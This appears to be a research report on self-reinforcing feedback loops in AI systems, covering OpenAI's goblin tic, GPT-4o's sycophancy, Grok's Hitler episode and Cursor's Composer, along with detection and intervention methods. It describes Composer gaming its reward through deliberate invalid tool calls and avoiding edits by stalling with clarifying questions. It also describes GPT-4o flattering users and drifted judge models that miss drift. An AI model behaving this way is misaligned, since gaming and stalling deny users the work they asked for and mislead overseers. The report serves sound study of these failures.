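After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal tics and found that its use of "goblin" had risen 175 percent and "gremlin" 52 percent, though OpenAI says the habit may have begun earlier. The habit did not look alarming at that level. A few months later, GPT-5.4 used the words noticeably more, and the company investigated again.

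This time it found a strong clue in how often "goblin" appeared under one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The prompt for that personality, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

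The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the model for the Nerdy personality with a special reward meant to encourage a playful style. It later used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses with "goblin" or "gremlin".

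As training went on, mentions also rose in responses without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in responses with it. If training tripled a rate of 1 in 100 under the Nerdy prompt, it would also roughly triple a rate of 1 in 8,000 elsewhere. This pattern makes sense if training made the words more likely in general and taught the model little about when to use them. It could arise without anyone reusing the outputs as training data, because the same weights produce both kinds of response.

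OpenAI thinks that reuse then added to the habit, in a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often in the responses it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of these responses for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning makes the words more likely still.

The first three steps are ordinary reinforcement learning, and the last two can carry the habit into another model. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

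### Did the reused outputs make it worse?

The rise in GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that reused outputs mattered, but the original reward alone might have caused it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its training may still have included the Nerdy reward even though the finished product had no Nerdy personality. OpenAI could separate the two effects by training one version of a model with the reward but without the creature examples, and another with the examples but without the reward. Nobody has published such an experiment. OpenAI's remedy doesn't separate the effects either, because it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time.

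The fifth step is the most doubtful. In controlled tests by Roe and colleagues, traits mostly persisted or faded when one model imitated another's responses. Fine-tuning on outputs that mentioned goblins may therefore have passed the habit on at about the same strength, while the reward caused most of the increase.

A rise over three models also does not establish runaway. In the recursion x(next) = g·x + d, if the reward adds a push of 1 in every generation (d = 1) and reused data give a gain of only 0.5 (g = 0.5), the habit measures 1, 1.5 and 1.75 in successive models and levels off at 2. Without carry-over it would stay at 1, so a continued rise suggests that something passed from model to model, provided the reward stayed equally strong. The larger rise in GPT-5.4 looks more like acceleration, but the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 may cover more than one turn of the loop, and OpenAI may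 have changed its personality training in between.

The goblin case therefore shows that outputs with an unwanted habit returned to training at least once, and the habit grew over the same period. The habit could also have passed to GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both generated synthetic data for it, although OpenAI had begun filtering out creature words by then.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

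In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

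Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Their effects may simply have added up, though a tipping point is also possible. For example, if three changes each added 2 points of flattery and testers noticed nothing below 5, each change would pass alone but the combination would fail.

Users had rated ChatGPT's responses and the ratings helped shape the next version, so in that sense outputs did return to the system. But only one cycle of the loop is on record. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and there is no sign that it had trained another version on people's reactions to the flattering one. The change was abrupt because OpenAI altered the reward and released the result to everyone within two days. In the drift equation, the push d changed, and nobody could observe whether the loop would have enlarged the result.

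The decision to launch was a second form of feedback. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on live traffic, seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it. These tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so they were poorly suited to revealing a fault in a reward based on the same ratings. Because they also select between whole models, a developer that always launched the version users preferred could make its models more flattering over many updates, even if no rating ever entered its training data.

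OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Memory might add a separate loop. OpenAI has seen users' stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that they do so broadly.

### Grok and its surname

The third case involved no retraining. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Grok's official account later blamed instructions to match the tone and context of the posts Grok was answering. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the account's explanation that these instructions made Grok reinforce leanings users had already introduced in a thread,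 including hate speech. According to LatestLY, the account traced the fault to code separate from the language model and said the fault had lasted 16 hours.

This first episode is weak evidence of a loop, because the explanation given for it involves users' posts, not Grok's own. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that praised Hitler within a day of its release in 2016, is also weak evidence. Michigan Public reports that users baited it into doing so. The episode shows how fast a chatbot's behaviour can change, but not that Tay's own outputs were fed back into it.

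Grok's outputs did reach a newer model a few days later. xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts, CBS News reported. By 13 July, people were complaining that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, gave its surname as "Hitler", according to TechIssuesToday. xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) also quotes, is that the model had no surname, searched the internet for one, and found the viral meme about "MechaHitler". People had shared the older model's output, which then appeared in the search results that the newer model read before answering.

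The loop completed one turn in about five days. A second turn was possible, since people posted the new answers on X, where later searches could find them, but nobody has shown that it happened. The reports also cover only one question, so they don't show that Grok's wider behaviour was getting worse. The case suggests that shocking answers are the most likely to return this way, because people share them far more often than dull ones, and a search for a chatbot's name tends to find what people have shared.

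xAI responded by changing the prompt. The new text told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and xAI later added that this applied "even when asked". Another new line, which The Decoder (2025) also reports, told Grok to form its answers independently of the stated beliefs of "past Grok". These instructions block retrieval but leave the meme online. It could still reach a later model's weights, because X has said it may use people's posts and their exchanges with Grok for training, as AARP notes.

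### A coding assistant that stopped editing

Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, has by far the fastest loop of the four, with a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues describe two behaviors it learned this way. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

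The other habit was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged them, even when Composer rarely edited anything. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

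Composer's loop is the only one of the four that could complete many cycles within weeks. But a steep fall in its editing rate does not require a gain above 1, because selection of constant strength can also cause it. Suppose that Composer makes edits in 80 percent of its responses and that each new version lowers the odds of an edit by 5 percent. The rate falls to 54 percent after five days (24 versions) and to 25 percent after ten days.

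Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use, because real users want their work done and each hack becomes a kind of bug report. The overall results partly support this. In a live comparison, the loop increased the number of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. In the editing case, though, users' reactions alone did not correct the reward, and Cursor's staff had to change it.

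### How closed is the loop today?

Most large chatbot companies now have permission to train on users' conversations with their products. A Stanford study, summarized in Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, found that six leading American developers feed users' inputs back into their models. ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans share chats for training by default, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic used to train on Claude chats only if users opted in, but in September 2025 it switched to using them unless users opt out, according to Wheeler's (2025) *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. xAI's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let logged-in users choose whether their chats are used for training.

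Google is the most explicit about collecting what its model writes. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in June 2026, lists Gemini's generated text, including its "thinking steps", among the data Google collects and may use to improve its models. If the "Keep Activity" setting is on, Google can train on saved chats. Human reviewers also judge some responses and write better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers. These corrections are a partly stable signal, although the reviewers start from what Gemini wrote.

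OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if they have opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google may likewise use feedback together with the last 24 hours of a person's chats. Because unrated conversations can come only from people who allow training, the available data is skewed towards immediate reactions. Business customers are a large exception, because OpenAI does not train on their data by default.

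These policies establish what companies may do, but not how often they train on live conversations or how much weight they give them. Known update schedules vary widely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, compared with five hours for Composer.

Memory closes the loop faster and is now a standard feature. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended Claude's memory to free users in March 2026. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that memory is on by default for individual users and that Claude saves information during a chat, so the next conversation can draw on it. ChatGPT goes further and rewrites its memory in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system, introduced in June 2026, that combines many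 past conversations and revises old entries, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore into a past one.

OpenAI evaluates that system on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. An assistant could do well on all three and still become more agreeable with each conversation. But these products mainly remember facts about the user, whereas the agents in the refund and coding experiments stored their own rated actions, so a model's habits have less chance to reinforce themselves. Claude also leaves politics, religion and health out of its memory unless the user chooses to include them, which removes much of the material from which a user and a chatbot could build a shared worldview.

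The memory and training routes can also connect. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use remembered information as well as chats to improve its models, if the user's training setting is on. A summary that ChatGPT wrote about one person could then become training data for a model that everyone uses.

### Speed, detection and reversal

The four cases differ more in how long they took to notice and undo than in how strongly the evidence points to amplification.

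| Case | Length of one turn | Time to detection | What reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Months | About four months from the first count to the cause | New rewards and filtered data, for later models only |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Weeks or months | Two days after full release | Return to the earlier version, in about 24 hours |
| Grok's surname | Days | At most four days after Grok 4's release | New prompt, though the meme remained online |
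| Composer's editing | About five hours | Not disclosed | New reward |

How quickly a problem is detected matters mainly relative to how long each turn of the loop takes. OpenAI caught the flattery in two days, long before another update was due. Composer's loop would have allowed nine new versions in the same time. The goblins took about four months to trace. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

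The GPT-4o case was the easiest to reverse because OpenAI still had the earlier version. But restoring an earlier model does not remove the conversations people had with the newer one. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and OpenAI mentions no step to keep the flattering replies, or users' ratings of them, out of later training. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, users who turn off the model improvement setting keep their stored chats out of future training runs, but not out of finished models or training that has already begun.

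## Can a runaway loop be detected early and interrupted?

OpenAI, xAI and Cursor have not published the measurements needed to calculate a loop gain, but a developer could make them. In Hardt's model without regularization, each change in a score equals the previous change multiplied by the gain. If a flattery score goes from 10 to 12 to 14.4 over three successive versions, the changes are 2 and 2.4, so the gain is 1.2. The developer does not need to know the strength of the outside push if it is constant, because subtracting one score from the next cancels it.

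The same calculation predicts where a stable loop will settle. If the scores were 10, 12 and 13.2, the gain would be 0.6 and the score would level off at 10 + 2/(1 − 0.6), or 15. If the loop includes a penalty of strength δ, multiplying the measured gain by 1 + δ gives the gain it would have without the penalty.

### How noise and outside changes spoil the estimate

Small errors in the scores can make the ratio useless. If each score can be off by one point, true scores of 10, 12 and 14.4 might be measured as 9, 13 and 13.4, which gives a gain of 0.1 instead of 1.2. If they were measured as 11, 11 and 15.4, the gain would be undefined because the first change is zero. If the errors are random with a standard deviation of one point, the developer would need about 180 times as many independent test questions to reduce the standard error of the gain to 0.1.

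Waiting longer between measurements also makes the estimated gain more precise. If the scores were measured five turns apart, they would be 10, 24.9 and 61.9, and one-point errors would leave the estimated gain between 1.16 and 1.25. But flattery would have grown sixfold by the last measurement.

The method fails when the environment changes, even if the scores are exact. Suppose the gain is only 0.5, but the outside push rises from 7 to 8.4 because a new group of users likes flattery more. Starting from 10, the next two scores are 0.5 × 10 + 7 = 12 and 0.5 × 12 + 8.4 = 14.4. These are the same scores as before, but this loop is stable. Hardt shows that successive changes no longer isolate the feedback once the push or the gain varies over time.

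His equations also suggest solving this by running two copies of the model under the same conditions from different starting levels. Any change in the push affects both copies equally, so the gap between them is multiplied by the gain alone. If one copy starts at 10 and the other at 50, and the gap grows from 40 to 48, the gain is 1.2. If each reading could be off by one point, the gain could be anywhere from 1.10 to 1.32. Each copy needs its own users or its own generated data, so the method works for a training pipeline or an agent's memory but not for a loop through the public web.

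An average score can also hide a runaway loop in one part of a test. Suppose flattery has a gain of 1.3 on medical questions, which make up a tenth of the test, and 0.5 on everything else. If every score rises by 1 point at first, the average rises by 0.58, 0.39, 0.33 and 0.34 points over the next four rounds. The developer would see the rises shrink for three rounds before the medical questions made them grow again.

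### Signs that a jump is near

A jump can follow a long period in which the score hardly moves, so developers also need warning signs that do not depend on a trend in the score. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Because the effects of each disturbance last longer, the system's state resembles its previous state more closely and its fluctuations grow.

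Their derivation is short. Let y be the distance from the resting point, a the share of it that survives one turn, and σ the size of the random shock that arrives each turn. Then y(next) = a·y + shock, and the variance of y settles where it equals a² times itself plus σ², which is at

σ²/(1 − a²).

Here a is the local loop gain, and the variance grows without limit as a approaches 1. The table applies this to the map used earlier, x(next) = d + 2x²/(1 + x²), whose low state disappears at d ≈ 0.135.

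| Push d | Low resting point | Local gain | Turns for a disturbance to halve | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.134 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 10 | 7.8 |

Between d = 0.13 and d = 0.134 the resting point barely moves, but the variance more than doubles.

A developer can measure the local gain directly, without waiting for a natural disturbance, by adding a few flattering examples to one copy's training data and timing the recovery. The disturbance can be too small to tip the system. But slow recovery does not prove that a jump is coming. Scheffer and colleagues note that the same signs appear before a steep but continuous change. The signs would also appear in a loop that had no second stable state but whose gain was rising towards 1.

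### When the signs fail

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for these early warning signs to work in climate science. The system must move slowly through the tipping point, the random shocks must be small and simple, there must be enough good data, and outside conditions must change slowly and in a consistent direction.

A jump triggered by chance violates the condition on shocks. The refund agent may have changed after a single well-rated episode, and its behaviour need not have become slower or more variable first. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that the classical signs may also fail when conditions change too fast for the system to follow. The signs can come late even when the system approaches a tipping point slowly. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*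 (2026) shows that in complex systems they may emerge only very close to the tipping point.

Most AI loops also produce too few observations to estimate the local gain precisely. With 20 turns of data, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.19 when the true gain is 0.53 and 0.12 when it is 0.84, so the difference between the two estimates would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. In a slow loop, collecting even 20 turns would take years.

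False alarms are a further problem. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, tested standard warning statistics on a simulated film recommender that learned from its own recommendations, and on two stock-market crises. To pass, a detector had to raise false alarms in 3 to 7 percent of the calm cases. None of the 105 settings tried on the recommender did. The closest raised false alarms for 1.4 percent of calm users, below the required range, but it still had some value because it caught 11 percent of the real events. The market results were worse, with a detector based on autocorrelation raising false alarms in 5 of 38 calm periods and catching 1 of 16 events.

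Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate is a burden for a developer who monitors many traits. With 200 traits, each check would produce about ten false alarms, so a single real alarm would be one of about 11. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that the value of a warning depends on how people respond to it and how much harm a mistaken response does. Repeating a test on a copy of the model does little harm, but withdrawing a widely used product would disrupt millions of people.

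### Tests on language models

Mullett left a full test on language models for later. Two other projects come closer to such a test, but neither shows that slower recovery or rising variance gives warning of a jump in a language model's feedback loop.

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained small language models on their own stories and measured their entropy, or how evenly they spread their predictions over possible next words. In all five runs, entropy fell below half its original value before the models visibly collapsed, typically two generations earlier. Zhang defined visible collapse as a lasting fivefold rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A stricter definition would have shortened the warning time.

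With GPT-2, entropy passed the halfway mark at generation 4, but by then perplexity had already doubled from its lowest value, so monitoring perplexity would also have revealed the problem. The alarm also went off at generation 2 in a run with 10 percent real text, which never collapsed. The early decline in entropy was still informative, because entropy fell by 24 percent over the first two generations while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0.

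Zhang then used such signals to reduce the share of synthetic text automatically. This prevented collapse, but randomly shuffling the schedule worked about as well, and a constant share with the same average worked slightly better, so the benefit came from using less synthetic text rather than from the timing.

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, by Hennick and Corlouer, looks for transitions within a single training run. The method records a model's loss on each of a fixed set of examples over many training steps and tests whether the losses start to move together, which suggests the model is learning something that affects all of them. A post explaining the work, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, reports that the signal preceded several known transitions, including emergent misalignment. But the researchers knew in advance what to look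 for, and the method can miss a change that none of the chosen examples reflects. The post also explains that some jumps give no warning, because the old state stays stable until the system leaves it.

### Forecasting the loss of rare cases

The gradual loss of rare cases may be easier to predict than an abrupt change. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) forecast this loss over six generations without running all six for every setting.

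Each generation in their study trains on 128 examples, some fresh and some written by the previous model. The team could calculate the exact chance that a sample contains any given number of rare examples. To find out how that number affects a model, they trained many models for one generation on samples with different numbers of rare examples. They combined the two results into a table of probabilities for moving from one number of rare examples to another, and applied it six times.

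The forecast was the probability that a model would end up producing the most typical rare cases less than half as often as it should. For nine of ten kinds of model, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, it was 16.4 points, because that model's behaviour changed over the generations in a way that did not show in a single generation. A separate check over several generations identified the problem. Estimates of loop gain have the same weakness when the environment changes.

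These were small models of two-dimensional data, plus a test on pictures of clothing, so the error rates may not hold for language. The clothing test also shows that measuring variety by counting categories can miss changes within a category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their proper share.

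### Detecting synthetic text before training

A developer can also try to measure how much model-written text is about to enter the loop. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores text by the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly its rare phrases run out, and how closely three small language models' estimates of its predictability match. In tests on text from a model family excluded from the scoring, the method rated a synthetic document as more suspicious than a human-written one 82 to 96 percent of the time.

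Setting the threshold was harder because a simple method with a target false positive rate of 5 percent wrongly flagged 21 percent of legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents, which are naturally repetitive. Choosing the threshold with a separate set of clean documents brought the rate to between 4 and 7 percent in every field.

The tests used only 12 documents of each kind per comparison, and the synthetic text came from models with at most 135 million parameters. Text from current models is probably harder to detect. Screening was also slow, taking 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens on one processor core, although it ran without GPUs or batch processing.

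A detector also removes some human text, and the loss may matter more if it comes mostly from a few specialized fields. In a small pruning test by Myakala and colleagues, removing three-quarters of a collection that was 70 percent synthetic also deleted some of the facts the model was supposed to learn. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes a gentler approach that uses the detector's confidence to decide how often to sample each document.

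### Which part of the loop to change

Interventions differ in whether they reset the model, weaken what returns to it, or stop the loop.

| Intervention | Main cost | What it cannot fix | After a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the original model | Useful learning since then | Faults in the original model or the data | Works if the developer also corrects the data and the push |
| Add fresh human data | Collecting and checking it | Biases that people share | Works, but requires more data |
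| Penalize distance from a reference model | Smaller improvements | Faults in the reference | Works if the reference predates the jump and the penalty is strong enough |
| Stop early against true answers | Later gains and a set of true answers | Values that have no answer key | Requires a saved earlier version |
| Filter reused outputs | Screening and lost human text | Traits carried by seemingly unrelated data | Requires a stricter filter, and a change already in the weights may remain |
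| Review or expire memories | Reviewers' time and lost lessons | Habits that have spread to other agents or to weights | Works if every derived record goes too |

Restarting is the most direct way to undo changes in the weights, and it stopped nearly all the growth in Roe and colleagues' preference-training experiments. But it also discards the product's improvements, and there are more of these to lose as time passes. A developer can reduce this loss by saving intermediate versions, but must then decide which of them predates the problem.

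Fresh data and filters weaken the returning influence, but they must weaken it much more after a jump than before it. In the map at d = 0.14, flattery eventually jumps to 1.55. If the developer weakens the returning term by 4 percent before the jump, the low state survives. After the jump, bringing flattery back down takes a 16 percent reduction. A penalty that pulls towards the original model behaves similarly, since δ = 0.02 is enough before the jump but 0.16 is needed after it.

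The developer still has some time to act after d crosses the threshold. When d rises from 0.13 to 0.14, lowering it again within about 20 turns lets the model return to its low state, because flattery has not yet passed the unstable point. Du Plessis and colleagues call this a safe overshoot. However, those 20 turns are the quiet period, when the developer sees the least reason to act.

A penalty also limits changes the developer wants. If a push of 1 towards better explanations has a gain of 0.5, the improvement settles at 2 without the penalty and at 0.67 with δ = 1.

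Xie and Hu report that researchers generally consider model collapse irreversible, but Zhang's small models partly recovered. Zhang took versions from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one run and retrained each on a mixture containing a little real text. With 0.5 percent real text and a short training run, perplexity (lower is better) fell to 64 for the generation 2 version but only to 124 for the generation 8 version. With 10 percent real text and four times as much training, all four versions ended between 37 and 41. Using less synthetic text from the start worked better than retraining later, with those runs ending between 11 and 14.

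Retraining may be easier if the model still retains part of a lost behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found, using an artificial grammar, that fine-tuning quickly stopped a model from producing sentences that used certain rules, but the model could still interpret those rules in context until it had been fine-tuned for much longer. If values are lost in the same way, a developer who acts early might only need to reactivate a value rather than teach it again. An unwanted habit could also remain in the model after training has suppressed it.

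Early stopping suits a single training run with a clear measure of success. In the mathematics runs, for example, true answers to 1 percent of the problems were enough to find the accuracy peak. Early stopping is less suited to a product that learns continuously, because stopping means giving up further updates. There is also no equivalent set of true answers for how flattering a model should be.

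Expiring memories can lower the loop gain without anyone identifying the harmful ones. In the earlier refund example, each record led to 5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.2 new ones. If the software deleted every record after four retrievals, the gain would be 0.96 and the habit would slowly fade. But if the agent copied refunds 60 percent of the time once most of its examples showed them, a limit of four retrievals would leave the gain at 1.92, and the limit would have to drop to two to bring it below 1. The same rule would delete useful lessons just as quickly, so the operator might exempt those that a person has checked. Telling an agent to treat its memories only as reference is easier, but it restored only some of the refusals in Shao and colleagues' coding test.

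### When the drifted model does the checking

Developers increasingly use models to filter training data, grade answers and summarize memories, because there is too much for people to read. If the checking model has drifted along with the model it checks, it may classify the drifted outputs as normal.

Suppose a loop has a gain of 1.2, and a filter cancels 40 percent of whatever deviation it detects. If the filter's standard stays fixed, the gain falls to 0.8 and the deviation fades. If the filter has absorbed half of the drift, it detects only half of the deviation and the gain is 1.0. If it has absorbed all of it, the gain is 1.2 again. In general, for a loop with gain g, a filter that cancels a share c of what it detects, and a checker that has absorbed a share m of the drift, the gain is

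g − c(1 − m).

Drift in the judge distorts measurements too. A judge that shared half the drift would score the flattery in the opening example at 5, 6 and 7.2 instead of 10, 12 and 14.4. The ratio between successive scores would still be 1.2, but the same noise would be twice as large relative to the scores, and a judge that shared all the drift would show no change.

One remedy is to freeze the checker, as Shafayat and colleagues did with their stored majority answers. But a frozen checker keeps its mistakes, and a model trained against it for long enough may learn to exploit them. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter trained on examples that people or machines labelled in the first few rounds. The filter selects later data to pull each new model back towards the good early examples. The paper's theory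 covers simple statistical distributions. If a machine supplied the labels, the filter would also pull models towards that machine's faults.

Using another company's model as the judge would reveal a quirk that only one model has, but not a tendency that both share. People can check the judge by grading a sample themselves. To detect a rise in flattering replies from 10 to 15 percent, they would need to grade about 350 replies from each version for the difference to be twice its standard error. That is easy for a model released every few months. If a loop produces a new version every five hours, they would have to grade about 50,000 replies a month, so the developer would probably have people check only some versions and rely on the judge alone for the rest.

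Summaries are harder to check than grades, because an agent may discard the records it has summarized, leaving only the drifted model's account. If the operator keeps the original records, a person or an earlier model can check a suspicious lesson against them and rewrite it.
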